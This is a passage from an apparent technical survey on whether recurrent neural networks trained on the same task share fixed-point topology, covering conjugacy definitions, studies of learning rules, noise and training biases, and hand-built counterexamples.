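averaged over all networks. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and well separated, close to 0 when they overlap, and negative when networks are closer to another group than to their own. A network with a score of 0.45 is, on average, 55 per cent as far from its own group as from the nearest other one. McMahan and colleagues obtained an average of that size when they grouped networks by learning rule on a simple motion-judging task with little input noise. With more noise the score was about zero.

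A score near zero means that the label does not predict the topology, but the networks' topologies may still differ. If there are four learning rules with 50 networks each, and under every rule half of the networks have one topology and half have another, the score is −0.02, because a network's distances to its own group and to the others are almost the same. McMahan and colleagues reported −0.023 for four groups of 50 on the high-noise version of the motion task. The example networks they plotted from each rule look alike, so there is no sign that their population was split in this way, but the score alone could not have shown a split. The distribution of distances would show one, because a split population has two peaks, one near the noise floor and one well above it.

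### What mathematicians mean by the same dynamics

Mathematicians have several definitions of when two dynamical systems are the same, and all of them are stricter than agreement between two graphs. Let F and G be the update rules of two networks, each at a constant input. They are topologically conjugate if there is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates φ, with a continuous inverse, such that

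φ(F(h)) = G(φ(h)) for every state h.

Taking a step in the first network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and then taking a step in the second network. Fixed points therefore correspond to fixed points, attractors to attractors, and a 39-step cycle to another 39-step cycle.

Topological equivalence is looser than conjugacy for systems in continuous time. The change of coordinates must carry each path of one system onto a path of the other, in the same direction, but the two systems may move along their paths at different speeds. Two oscillators with periods of one second and two seconds can be equivalent, but they can't be conjugate. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) describes equivalence as deforming one system into the other without ripping any path apart.

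The definitions become stricter if φ and its inverse must also be smooth, meaning that they have derivatives everywhere. For two systems dx/dt = f(x) and dy/dt = g(y), Chen and colleagues write the condition as

(∂φ/∂x) f(x) = c(x) g(φ(x)),

where c(x) is a positive function that allows for differences in speed. If c is 1 everywhere, the systems are smoothly conjugate (Chen and colleagues call them diffeomorphic). Otherwise they are smoothly orbitally equivalent. Smoothness has a large consequence. Differentiating the condition at a fixed point shows that the two Jacobians are the same matrix in different coordinates, apart from the factor c. Smooth conjugacy therefore preserves every eigenvalue, and smooth orbital equivalence preserves the ratios between the eigenvalues at each fixed point.

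The names of these relations vary between papers. Moriel, Ricci and Nitzan (2023), in *Let's Do the Time-Warp-Attend*, define both conjugacy and equivalence but use a third relation, "dynamical equivalence", in which g(y) = f(φ⁻¹(y)). This relation moves each vector of the flow to a new position without changing its direction. If f(x) = −x and φ reverses the sign of x, then g(y) = y, and an attractor has become a repeller. They warn that stability may not carry over. Because the relation can match an attractor with a repeller, it would be useless for comparing memories.

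### The Hartman–Grobman theorem

Researchers who classify a fixed point by counting its unstable directions rely on the Hartman–Grobman theorem. Under this theorem, a system close to a fixed point is topologically conjugate to its linear approximation if no eigenvalue lies exactly on the border between decay and growth. That border is a modulus of 1 for a network that updates in steps and a real part of 0 in continuous time. The usual discrete-time version also requires that no eigenvalue be 0, so that the update can be inverted nearby. In continuous time, any two such fixed points with the same numbers of stable and unstable directions are therefore conjugate in some neighbourhood. In discrete time, matching these numbers is not enough. In one dimension, for example, approaching a fixed point from one side is not conjugate to approaching it by hopping from side to side.

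The theorem does not apply to a perfect line attractor, because the eigenvalue along the line is 1. It also holds only in a region of unspecified size around the fixed point, so it cannot be used to determine where a path goes after leaving that region. The edges of the graph supply some of this information.

Topological conjugacy does not preserve the time scale of a memory. A one-unit system that multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step is topologically conjugate to one that multiplies its state by 0.999, even though the second holds a stored value about a hundred times as long. Raising the size of the second system's state to a power of about 105, while keeping its sign, turns each multiplication by 0.999 into a multiplication by 0.9. This change of coordinates is continuous in both directions, but its inverse is not smooth at zero, so only the smooth definitions distinguish the two memories.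 The table lists what each relation preserves.

| Relation | Limit cycles | Timing | Eigenvalues at fixed points | Distances and angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal transition graphs | Not recorded | Discarded | Only whether each point is stable | Mostly discarded |
| Topological equivalence | Preserved | Discarded | Only the numbers of stable and unstable directions | Discarded |
| Topological conjugacy | Preserved, with their periods | Preserved step for step | Only the numbers of stable and unstable directions | Discarded |
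| Smooth orbital equivalence | Preserved | Discarded | Preserved up to one factor at each point | Discarded |
| Smooth conjugacy | Preserved, with their periods | Preserved step for step | Preserved | Discarded |

### Why equal graphs are weaker evidence than conjugacy

Two systems in the plane show how much a graph can leave out. In both, the state circles the origin at a constant rate. In the first, its distance r from the origin follows dr/dt = −r, so every state spirals in. In the second, dr/dt = −r(1 − r)(2 − r), so states that start within a distance of 1 spiral in, but those that start further out approach a limit cycle at r = 2. Each system has a single fixed point, an attractor, and every run that starts near it returns. Both graphs are therefore one node with a loop, and the distance between them is zero. But the second system has two limit cycles, including an unstable one at r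 = 1, and the first has none, so no continuous change of coordinates can turn one system into the other.

One remedy is to include cycles among the nodes. Moriel and colleagues mention Conley–Morse theory, an established theory whose graphs have a node for each long-term behaviour, but set it aside because it requires the system's equations. A trained network's equations are known, so for RNNs the obstacle is more likely to be the number of dimensions.

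The comparison can also assign a nonzero distance to equivalent networks, because the edge weights depend on geometry as well as topology. Two unconnected one-bit units make a two-bit memory with a repeller at the centre and four attractors, one in each quadrant. A random start near the centre reaches each attractor with probability ¼. Drawing the same network in skewed coordinates, with axes at 60 degrees instead of 90, turns the quadrants into wedges of 60 and 120 degrees. The probabilities become ⅙ and ⅓, and the distance from the original is about 0.17. The two versions are smoothly conjugate, so they are the same system by any of the definitions above. Replacing every positive weight with a 1 before comparing would remove this effect, but rare transitions would then count as much as common ones.

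The graph is a weaker comparison than conjugacy, but it applies to more networks. Conjugate systems must have the same number of dimensions, so the 64-unit and 256-unit networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained can't be conjugate over their full state spaces. They could be conjugate only on the low-dimensional surfaces where their activity takes place. This is one reason to read Al Mubasher and Awad's phrase "dynamically equivalent solutions" loosely. Another is that nobody in the 2019 study looked for a change of coordinates.

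Topological equivalence is hard to establish, so Göring and colleagues replaced it with three conditions that a computer can check when they tested whether a trained model had captured the system that produced its data. For a given starting state, the Lyapunov exponents (average rates at which nearby states separate or converge) must have the same signs in both systems, the largest exponents must agree to within 25 per cent, and the sets where the two paths end up must lie close together. They repeat the test over a grid of starting states and report the fraction that fail. A missing attractor therefore counts in proportion to the size of the region that leads to it, whereas that size has no direct effect on the graph. They call the three conditions weaker than equivalence, but the last two require agreement on rates and positions, which equivalence ignores. These requirements make sense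 for a model meant to copy a known system, but two separately trained networks could fail the test even if they were conjugate.

Two networks can be exactly conjugate at one constant input and still respond differently to other inputs. The earlier pair of one-unit memories, with input weights of 3 and 5, are conjugate at zero input without any change of coordinates, yet a half-size pulse flips only one of them. If the same φ satisfies φ(F(h, x)) = G(φ(h), x) for every input x that the networks might receive, and matched states produce the same output, then networks that start from matched states will give identical outputs for every sequence of those inputs. Methods that learn a change of coordinates, such as Chen and colleagues' DFORM, look for φ directly, but a match found at one input has to be checked at the others.

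## Evidence that networks trained on one task share a topology

Most of the evidence for a shared topology comes from a study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. Later studies extended the comparison to other learning rules, other levels of noise and written language. They often found the same agreement, but also found conditions under which the topologies differ. Some of the agreement seems to come from how researchers train networks rather than from the tasks.

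### Four architectures and three tasks

The vanilla RNN was the simplest of the four architectures. The other three (the update-gate RNN, the GRU and the LSTM) have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step to set how much of its previous value a unit keeps. The activation function was either tanh or ReLU. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each of the 96 configurations. They excluded LSTMs with ReLU from the sine-wave task because those networks failed to learn it. All the other networks reached a low error, so differences in performance are unlikely to explain differences in their dynamics.

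Flip-flop trials lasted 100 steps, with a 5 per cent chance of a pulse at each step, so the network had to hold a memory for 20 steps or more on average. Sine-wave trials lasted 500 steps. Context-dependent integration trials lasted 30 steps, and the network had to output the running total.

On all three tasks, representational geometry, measured by SVCCA, differed systematically with architecture and activation function. Topology differed much less. For the flip-flop, the architectures were close together in the maps of graph distances (computed from transition probabilities). For the sine wave, the maps showed no systematic difference by architecture or activation function. For context-dependent integration, the networks grouped by activation function but not strongly by architecture.

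That last result is an exception to the paper's main claim, and later work suggests that it was not due to chance. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that the activation function influences the configuration of fixed points as well as the geometry. McMahan and colleagues found an effect of activation function on topology in a simple motion-judging task, but not in context-dependent integration. Their networks only had to give a final choice, whereas the 2019 networks had to report a running total, which may explain why the two studies disagree.

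The gated networks also integrated evidence differently. Maheswaranathan and colleagues took the linear approximation around each fixed point and gave it one unit of relevant evidence, which a perfect integrator would turn into an output of 1. They removed the approximation's modes (eigenvectors) one at a time, starting with those with the smallest eigenvalues, to see how many the network needed. A vanilla network needed only one mode, with an eigenvalue of about 1, whereas the gated networks had many modes with eigenvalues near 1 and spread the output across them.

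The gates probably account for this. A unit whose gate is at 0.97 keeps 40 per cent of its value over a 30-step trial without input from any other unit, so a gated network can have many slow directions that have little to do with the task. The paper's conclusion that all the architectures use "essentially the same integration strategy" fairly describes how they accumulate evidence. But a disturbance that pushes the state off the line would tend to fade more slowly in a gated network, so the architectures could still differ in their wider behaviour.

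The paper's strongest argument against relying on geometry is still that untrained networks resembled trained ones more than some trained networks resembled each other. A shared activation function does not fully explain this result, because even an untrained ReLU network correlated more strongly with a trained tanh network, as measured by SVCCA, than a trained ReLU network did. The score probably reflects the inputs that all the networks shared. The paper gives no graph distances for untrained networks, but topology would probably separate them from trained ones, because a network with weak random weights has a single attractor, like the one-unit network with a weight of 0.9, and so has neither eight memories nor a line.

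### Four learning rules and five levels of noise

Every network in the 2019 study learned by gradient descent, so the study could not show whether other ways of learning lead to the same topology. McMahan and colleagues compared four learning rules:

- **Backpropagation through time** computes how each weight affects the error over the whole trial and adjusts the weights to reduce it.
- **A genetic algorithm** starts with 50 random networks, keeps the best five and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of them.
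- **A Hebbian rule** changes a connection according to the joint activity of the two units it links, scaled by whether the trial went better or worse than usual.
- **Full-FORCE** trains the network to match the activity of a second, random network that receives the correct output as an extra input.

Training stopped when a network exceeded 90 per cent accuracy. In the simplest task, modelled on judging the direction of moving dots, the network received one noisy input for 750 milliseconds and then had to output +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the input's mean. The mean was at most 0.19 from zero and the noise had a variance of 1, so a single sample was a poor guide to the sign. The other tasks were versions of context-dependent integration with two to six streams.

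At that level of noise, the learning rule had no visible effect on topology. The silhouette scores for both topology and geometry were close to zero on the motion task and two-stream integration, so topology was no more universal than geometry on these tasks. The scores diverged only as the number of streams grew. With six streams, networks trained by backpropagation and by the genetic algorithm had a score of 0.44 for geometry and 0.0007 for topology. This result covers only two of the four learning rules, because the other two could not reach 90 per cent accuracy with more than two streams.

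In the motion task, the networks' topologies did depend on the learning rule when there was less noise. The table gives the silhouette scores for topology when McMahan and colleagues grouped the networks by learning rule.

| Variance of the input noise | Motion task | Two-stream integration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
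| 1.0 | −0.03 | 0.004 |

The learning rule may not be the only cause of the high scores. The Hebbian and full-FORCE networks used tanh because 1 + tanh, which the other two groups used, caused difficulties in training. The paper reports that the activation function affects topology in the motion task, so some of the 0.45 could come from the difference in activation functions.

#### Transient and stable integration

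The noise level during training changed how the networks integrated. Networks trained with little noise had a single attractor for each constant input, including zero. McMahan and colleagues call this strategy transient integration. While evidence arrives, the state moves towards the attractor for that input. If the input then stops, the only attractor is at an output of zero, and the state drifts back to it along a line of slow points, so the network gradually loses its decision.

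Networks trained with more noise had two attractors when the input was zero or small, one for each choice. In this strategy, called stable integration, the state settles at the nearer attractor when the input stops, and the output keeps its sign indefinitely. The one-unit network shows the same contrast between weights of 0.9 and 2.

In training, the input lasted until the end of the trial, so both strategies scored well. The difference appeared only when McMahan and colleagues switched the input off halfway through. This is good evidence that topology can be informative, because networks with different numbers of attractors also behaved differently outside the training conditions, which the training score did not show.

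Noise probably has this effect because it changes how many samples a network must combine. Averaging T independent samples divides the variance of the noise by T, so a network trained with a variance of 0.1 needs only a tenth as many samples as one trained with a variance of 1, and it can forget the early part of the trial. With more noise, the network has to retain evidence for longer and still drive its output to +1 or −1 when the evidence is weak. An eigenvalue slightly above 1 along the line does both, and it also replaces the single attractor with two.

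#### Why more contexts removed the effect

McMahan and colleagues then trained networks by backpropagation alone, at noise variances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and grouped them by noise level. The topology score was 0.23 in the motion task and 0.10 with two streams. With three to six streams it was between −0.007 and −0.002, so the noise level no longer predicted the topology.

The paper suggests that a more complex task leaves fewer possible solutions. Alternatively, the extra streams may cause interference that does not shrink with the noise. Each irrelevant stream has its own mean, which can be as large as the relevant stream's, and any part of that mean that leaks into the total will bias the decision. A network with five streams to ignore may therefore need a robust strategy even when the noise is low. The paper does not test either explanation.

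The claim has sometimes been repeated without these limits. Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote only of "hints of universality" in their discussion. In their August 2026 survey, Al Mubasher and Awad cite that study for the statement that across trained networks "the topology of these objects is conserved", and they describe it without mentioning the activation function or the noise.

### Line attractors in networks that read reviews

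The laboratory tasks are simple and artificial. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also looked for a shared structure in networks that classify the sentiment of ordinary text. They trained the same four architectures on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They analysed only the best-performing networks for each of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset, so the study does not measure how much networks vary from one random seed to the next.

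Nearly all the networks had an approximate line attractor. The slowest mode of the Jacobian at a point on the line describes how a word moves the state along it. The mode's left eigenvector, ℓ, determines how much of a push the network retains, and its right eigenvector, r, is the direction in which the retained part moves the state. A word whose immediate effect on the state is v therefore produces a lasting shift of about (ℓ · v) r. The product ℓ · v had one sign for positive words such as "amazing" and the opposite sign for negative words such as "horrible", and it was close to zero for neutral words. The direction r ran along the line, which was aligned with the readout, so the networks in effect counted positive and negative words.

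A bag-of-words classifier does the same thing explicitly, by adding up a fixed weight for each word and ignoring the order. On IMDB it beat all four architectures, scoring 88.5 per cent accuracy against their 86.9 to 88.0. On Yelp the three gated architectures beat it. The GRU scored 95.8 per cent against the classifier's 93.4, making 37 per cent fewer errors. Counting along the line attractor that these networks share cannot explain that improvement, so the gated networks must also compute something else. The paper suggests that they may detect phrases such as "not bad", by some mechanism that its analysis did not find.

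This account also rests on imperfect linear approximations. They predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10 per cent, but the errors accumulated over a review, and a linearised copy of the network classified much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the copy's poor accuracy came from the approximation rather than from linearity itself.

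The vanilla RNN trained on Yelp was a clear exception. It had an unstable oscillation, yet it scored 93.0 per cent, almost the same as the bag-of-words classifier.

If the task determines the topology, changing the task should change the topology in a predictable way. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) provides a later test of this. To sort documents into N categories, a network needs only the differences between the category scores, which amount to N − 1 numbers. The trained networks had attractors with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories. When each document could carry any combination of N labels, the network had to track N separate quantities, and the attractor was an N-dimensional hypercube. For ordered categories, the attractor had two dimensions, one for sentiment and one for intensity. These results are stronger evidence than another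 set of line attractors would be, because a bias towards one structure would not make the number of dimensions depend on the kind of labelling.

### Does the agreement come from the task or from the training?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues argued that if the task determines a property of trained networks, we should expect to find the same property in brain circuits that perform the task. But if several topologies could solve the task and gradient descent tends to produce one of them, a brain that learns differently might use another.

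In 2019, a second referee for NeurIPS wrote that the tasks "seem to have only one possible solution strategy", so the topology result "could be somewhat trivial". This is partly right for the flip-flop task. A network that must hold any of eight memories indefinitely needs eight separate regions that trap its state. Eight attracting fixed points are the simplest way to provide them, although a memory could also be a limit cycle if the readout ignored the oscillation.

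A network with eight attractors must often have other fixed points too. If a continuous-time network's activity stays bounded and none of its fixed points has an eigenvalue with zero real part, the Poincaré–Hopf theorem implies that fixed points with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The ideal cube has 14 of the first kind (eight attractors and six saddles on the faces) and 13 of the second. Because attractors have no unstable directions, they count as even, so any such network with eight attractors must have at least seven unstable fixed points. Finding saddles among the attractors is therefore not independent evidence of a shared strategy.

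The theorem can also show that a search has missed fixed points. Sussillo and Barak list 26 fixed points, 10 even and 16 odd, so the search must have missed at least seven unless some of the points were borderline cases.

The objection does not apply to every task. Turner and colleagues found tasks for which ordinary training produces several topologies. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also reports that networks with similar performance can differ greatly in their internal workings. If a task has several solutions and the trained networks still share a topology, something in the training must be selecting one of those solutions.

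#### A bias towards simple solutions

Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, found that the output required on unused channels affects whether tasks share attractors. They trained networks on pairs of tasks, each with its own input and output channels. When a network could output anything on the unused channel, the two tasks could share attractors, and in nearly all the networks they did. A linear classifier could not separate these networks' states by task. When a network had to keep the unused channel at zero, this requirement forced the tasks apart, and the networks formed separate attractors.

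Turner and Barak trace this bias to the order in which attractors appear. Early in training, the only attractor is at the origin, and inputs from both tasks lead to it. As training strengthens the recurrent weights, an eigenvalue of the weight matrix passes 1, the origin becomes unstable, and two attractors form, one on either side of it, just as in the one-unit network when its weight passes 1. Inputs from both tasks then lead to this pair. If the network can reduce the error for both tasks there, it doesn't need more attractors. When the network had to hold two bits at once, a second eigenvalue passed 1 later in training, another pair of attractors appeared, and the network ended with four.

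The first NeurIPS referee had asked whether a gated network that started close to a vanilla network's solution would move away from it. In a similar test, Turner and Barak took networks that had formed separate attractors and continued training them, with added noise, in the setting that allows shared attractors. The networks kept their separate attractors, so that setting has at least two stable solutions. Networks trained from scratch agree on the simpler one because of where training starts, not because of the task alone.

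McMahan and colleagues found that a genetic algorithm and a Hebbian rule led to the same topology on the noisy tasks, so backpropagation is not the only method that produces agreement. But the networks trained with all four rules started with random recurrent weights of the same strength, so a bias from those starting weights could have affected them all.

#### Dynamic collapse

In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained 500 networks to remember a point on a circle and reproduce it after a delay. The initial recurrent weights ranged from zero to strong enough to cause chaos. Whatever the initial strength, the networks typically ended with a ring of fixed points in a low-dimensional part of the state space. The paper calls this dynamic collapse and attributes it to the structure of the network "over and above the nature of the underlying task".

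The explanation follows one step of gradient descent. The resulting change in the network's activity is

δz = −P K P\*(error).

Here P\* carries the error backward through time, K converts it into a change of weights and then into a change in the state's motion, and P carries that change forward through the trial. P and P\* can act in many dimensions, but K has few effective dimensions when the network's activity and input have few. This is because recurrent weights multiply the activity and input weights multiply the input, so a weight update can alter the motion only through patterns of activity and input that occur. Even in networks that started with the strongest weights, K had only about seven effective dimensions.

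This explains why each training step makes low-dimensional changes, but not why the networks share a ring topology, since a low-dimensional space can also contain four attractors or a limit cycle. A ring is the natural way to store a position on a circle, so the task probably determined the shape while gradient descent kept the solution low-dimensional.

#### The same memory task without a slow mode

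The clearest way to separate the effects of task and training is to solve the same task in a different way. In earlier work, Qian and Pehlevan obtained alternative solutions to standard tasks by penalising similarity between networks. Their *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) uses a task simple enough to analyse mathematically, in which a linear network receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. They show that gradient descent from small initial weights finds a solution with a single slow mode, which holds the value much as a line attractor would. This solution resembles the one with the smallest possible weights.

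They then looked for solutions that use as little activity as possible. These networks pass the pulse along a chain of activity patterns, amplifying it at each stage, so that it reaches the output at time τ and then dies away. The total activity can be as low as about πτ/N for N units, within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum, τ/N. The chain network and the network with the slow mode both give the correct output at time τ, but their outputs differ afterwards. At 1.5τ, the output of a chain of 100 patterns is less than a ten-thousandth of its peak, while the network with the slow mode still holds nearly the full value.

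The task therefore does not require a slow mode. Gradient descent produces one because it tends towards small weights, but a brain that also has to limit its activity may not use one. A drawback of the chain is that it amplifies noise along with the signal. Qian and Pehlevan compared their solutions with recordings from premotor cortex, where the patterns that account for most of the activity are not the ones with the most influence on behaviour. A model that combined robustness to noise with a moderate limit on activity reproduced this mismatch best. The small-weight solution that standard training tends to produce has no such mismatch, because a single pattern both carries the activity and controls the output.

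## Cases where the topology matches but the function does not

Two networks can have the same fixed points, with the same stability and the same routes between them, and still differ in how inputs move the state, how fast the state changes, how the readout turns states into outputs, or what the state does on its way to a fixed point. Most of the clearest examples are hand-designed networks, so they show that this can happen but not how often it happens in training.

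### Different responses to the same input

At zero input, the one-unit memory h_t = tanh(w·h_{t−1} + x_t) has a repeller at 0 and an attractor on either side, at ±0.958 when w = 2 and ±0.859 when w = 1.5. The two versions have the same transition graph and are even topologically conjugate.

Suppose each network is resting at its negative attractor, −p, when a single pulse of size x arrives. The next state is tanh(x − w·p), which is positive only if x is greater than w·p. This threshold is about 1.92 for w = 2 and 1.29 for w = 1.5. A pulse of 1.5 moves the first network to −0.39, and it then falls back to −0.958. The same pulse moves the second network to +0.21, and it climbs to +0.859. A weaker pulse, of size 1, must last three steps to flip the first network and two to flip the second. If training used only single-step pulses of size 2, neither network would make errors, and these differences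 would not show in their training behaviour or their topology.

Inputs can make a much larger difference than this. For example, a network of nine tanh units can have three memory units and six switch units. Each memory unit is a one-bit memory with w = 2, so at zero input the network has eight attractors at the corners of a cube. Each memory unit has two switch units, one to push it up and one to push it down. A switch unit stays off, at almost exactly −1, unless an input pulse reaches it, and even then it turns on only if certain memory units are high and others are low.

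This network is a 3-bit flip-flop with one set of input weights and a counter with another. In the flip-flop, three input channels feed the three memory units directly, and the switch units never turn on. In the counter, the first channel feeds only the switch units, and the other two channels do nothing. Each pulse flips the lowest bit, flips the middle bit if the lowest was high, and flips the top bit if both of the others were high, so the network counts from zero to seven and then starts again. If all the bits start low, three pulses of +1 on the first channel leave the flip-flop with one bit high, because the second and third pulses set a bit that is already high. The same pulses leave the counter with two bits high, which is three in binary.

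The two networks have the same recurrent weights and biases, so at zero input they have the same update rule and share all 27 fixed points, every eigenvalue and every path through the state space. Having eight attractors at zero input is therefore evidence that a network can hold three bits, but it is not evidence of how the network uses those bits.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the pulses to zero when they searched for fixed points, so their graphs could not have distinguished these two networks. This was not a problem in their study, because every network had learned the flip-flop to a low error and none could have been a counter. The risk is greater when someone compares a trained network with a brain area, or with a model fitted to recordings, because nobody knows exactly what the second system computes. Even two flip-flops trained to a low error may have different thresholds.

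### Different time scales

A single linear unit, h_t = a·h_{t−1} + x_t, with a between 0 and 1 has one fixed point when its input is zero, an attractor at 0. With a = 0.99, the unit retains 37 per cent of a value after 100 steps. With a = 0.5, it retains less than one part in 10³⁰. The two units are topologically conjugate, like the pair with factors of 0.9 and 0.999 described earlier.

This difference matters for any task that requires adding up evidence. Suppose the input is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0.1 or −0.1, and we guess the sign of the mean from the sign of the state after a long run. The slower unit in effect averages about 200 samples, and the guess is correct 92 per cent of the time. The faster unit averages about three, and the guess is correct 57 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Both units would fall under "transient integration",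 McMahan and colleagues' term for networks with a single attractor at each constant input.

Repeating the search at other constant inputs would not distinguish the two units. At any constant input x, each unit has exactly one attractor, at 100x for the slower unit and 2x for the faster one, and a topological comparison does not depend on where the attractor is. The eigenvalues do distinguish them, at 0.99 for the slower unit and 0.5 for the faster one.

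### A readout that misreads an intact memory

Two networks can even pass through exactly the same states and give different answers. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, studies networks that add two binary numbers one digit at a time, starting from the lowest digit. At each step the input S is the sum of the two current digits, which is 0, 1 or 2. The network must output one digit of the answer and remember whether to carry a 1. One of the paper's hand-built solutions has three units:

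h₁ ← tanh(2S + h₁ − 2)

h₂ ← tanh(2S + h₁)

h₃ ← tanh(2S + h₁ − 4)

The h₁ on the right is the value from the previous step. Its sign stores the carry, positive for 1 and negative for 0. The network outputs the digit 1 if y is positive and 0 if y is negative, where

y = −tanh(4)·h₁ + tanh(2)·(h₂ + h₃).

With this readout, the network adds numbers of any length correctly. Anselmi then considers the simpler readout y = −h₁ + h₂ + h₃. This introduces an error that appears only after a long run of steps with S = 1, although the change looks harmless because tanh(4) is about 0.999 and tanh(2) about 0.964.

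When S = 1, the first rule reduces to h₁ ← tanh(h₁). This shrinks h₁ toward zero at every step but never changes its sign, so the network retains the carry. If S = 0 comes next and the carry is 1, the correct output is 1. The simpler readout gives that output only if h₁ is still above about 0.038. After about 1,030 consecutive steps with S = 1, h₁ falls below that value, and the network then outputs 0 even though it still stores the carry correctly.

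The topology of the recurrent dynamics does not change in this failure, although the paper calls it a "topological breakdown". The two versions have the same fixed points at each of the three inputs, the same Jacobians and the same trajectories. Labelling each fixed point with its output would not reveal the error either. Both readouts give the digit 0 at the fixed point for S = 0 and the digit 1 at the fixed point for S = 2. At the fixed point for S = 1, both give exactly y = 0, which corresponds to neither digit.

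This is an extreme case, since the wrong answer requires two numbers of more than a thousand digits with an unusual pattern. Anselmi's remedy is to raise the recurrent weight from 1 to 1.3 and slightly adjust two of the biases, which gives h₁ two attractors when S = 1, at about +0.72 and −0.78. The carry then no longer fades, and the simpler readout works. Trained networks could fail in a similar way, because the readout is fitted only to states that the network visits during training. A longer delay may take the network to a new state that the readout decodes incorrectly.

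### One fixed point, two ways to remember

The slow mode and the chain that Qian and Pehlevan found for their stimulus-recall task show how the same topology can conceal two different mechanisms. Their linear network runs in continuous time:

dh/dt = −h + Wh + b·x(t)

y = c·h

Here W holds the recurrent weights, b the input weights and c the readout weights, which have length 1. A pulse of size z at time 0 sets the state to z·b, and the output must equal z at time τ.

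Without recurrent connections, the state decays as e^(−t), so for τ = 10 the input weight would have to be about 22,000 for the output to be right at time τ. The slow mode avoids this. If W = α·ccᵀ, with α just below 1, the recurrence almost cancels the decay along the readout direction, and the output is

y(t) = z·e^((1−α)(τ−t)).

With α = 0.99, it starts at 1.1z, passes through z at time 10 and is still 0.9z at time 20.

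This solution keeps the weights small. Qian and Pehlevan define the weight cost as the sum of the squared recurrent and input weights, which is 2.2 for α = 0.99. They prove that when τ is at least 1, no stable network has a weight cost below 2, and that the slow mode's weight cost approaches 2 as α approaches 1. But the slow mode produces a lot of activity, because it holds the value throughout the delay and long afterwards. The activity cost, which is the squared length of the state summed over all time for a pulse of typical size, is 61 for α = 0.99. Faster decay lowers this cost, but not below about 27 for a slow mode of this form with this delay.

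Penalising activity instead favours the chain. Each activity pattern decays at a rate a and drives the next one with a strength k, and only the last pattern reaches the output. In the simplest version, the pulse enters at the far end of a chain of N patterns. If a = (N − 1)/τ, and the input weight gives the correct answer at time τ, the output is

y(t) = z·(t/τ)^(N−1)·e^((N−1)(1−t/τ)).

With 100 patterns, the output halfway through the delay is less than a hundred-millionth of z. It rises to z at time τ and then decays. With the best input weights and strong amplification, the activity penalty for τ = 10 approaches 0.31. But the chain needs a decay rate of about 10 and connections stronger than that, so the penalty on the recurrent weights alone exceeds 18,000.

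Both networks have a single fixed point, an attractor at the origin. All of their eigenvalues have negative real parts, so the networks are also conjugate if they have the same number of units.

The two respond differently to noise, however. Qian and Pehlevan measure a network's sensitivity to noise as the variance that constant background noise eventually produces in the output. They prove that this sensitivity multiplied by the network's activity cost is at least τ². When τ = 10, a chain with an activity cost of 0.31 must therefore have a sensitivity of at least 318, while the slow mode with α = 0.99 has a sensitivity of 50.

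#### How far the fixed points really match

Counting slow points as well as true fixed points does not reliably separate the two networks. In the slow network, at a distance of 1 from the origin along the slow mode, the state moves at a speed of 0.01. This gives q = 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a search that accepts slow points with q up to 10⁻⁴ would report a line attractor. But a strongly amplifying chain also has a line of slow points. Suppose each connection is twice as strong as the decay (k = 2a) and each pattern is twice as active as the one that drives it. Every pattern except the first then gains exactly as much activity as it loses. The first has no input, but it is only very weakly active. With 100 patterns, the state moves at a speed of only about 10⁻²⁹ at a distance of 1 from the origin, so the same search would report a line attractor for both networks. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹², it could report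 one for the chain alone, although only the slow network stores the value on such a line.

But ordinary training may not produce the match. Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent from small weights finds the stable slow mode only if something keeps the recurrent weights from becoming unstable. Otherwise, α rises above 1 for any τ greater than 2. Their equation gives an α of about 1.15 for τ = 10, which makes the origin a saddle. An output that is correct at time 10 then roughly doubles by time 15.

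In their nonlinear version of the task, which is closer to what researchers usually train, the topologies no longer match, so the fixed points do distinguish the two mechanisms. The units use tanh, the stimulus is either +1 or −1, and the output must stay correct for a period of time instead of a single moment. Networks trained with a strong weight penalty stored the two stimuli at separate attractors. When the weight penalty fell below a critical value relative to the activity penalty, these attractors disappeared, and the networks relied on timed sequences of activity.

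### A single fixed point is compatible with almost any function

More generally, a network can forget its starting state, settle at a single fixed point for every constant input, and still compute almost any function of its recent inputs.

The general result concerns functions with fading memory, in which inputs from the distant past have a vanishing effect on the present output. Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, proved that a finite-dimensional linear system followed by a nonlinear readout can approximate any time-invariant function of this kind over all time, not only over a finite interval. A stable linear system has exactly one fixed point at each constant input, so systems with the same fixed-point topology can compute different functions, with all the differences in the readout.

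The readouts of most RNNs are only weighted sums, so the nonlinearity has to come from the recurrent units. *Echo state networks are universal* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2018) proves that networks of this kind can approximate any fading-memory function in discrete time, as long as the inputs stay within fixed bounds. An echo state network has the same equations as a vanilla RNN, although in practice people usually train only its readout.

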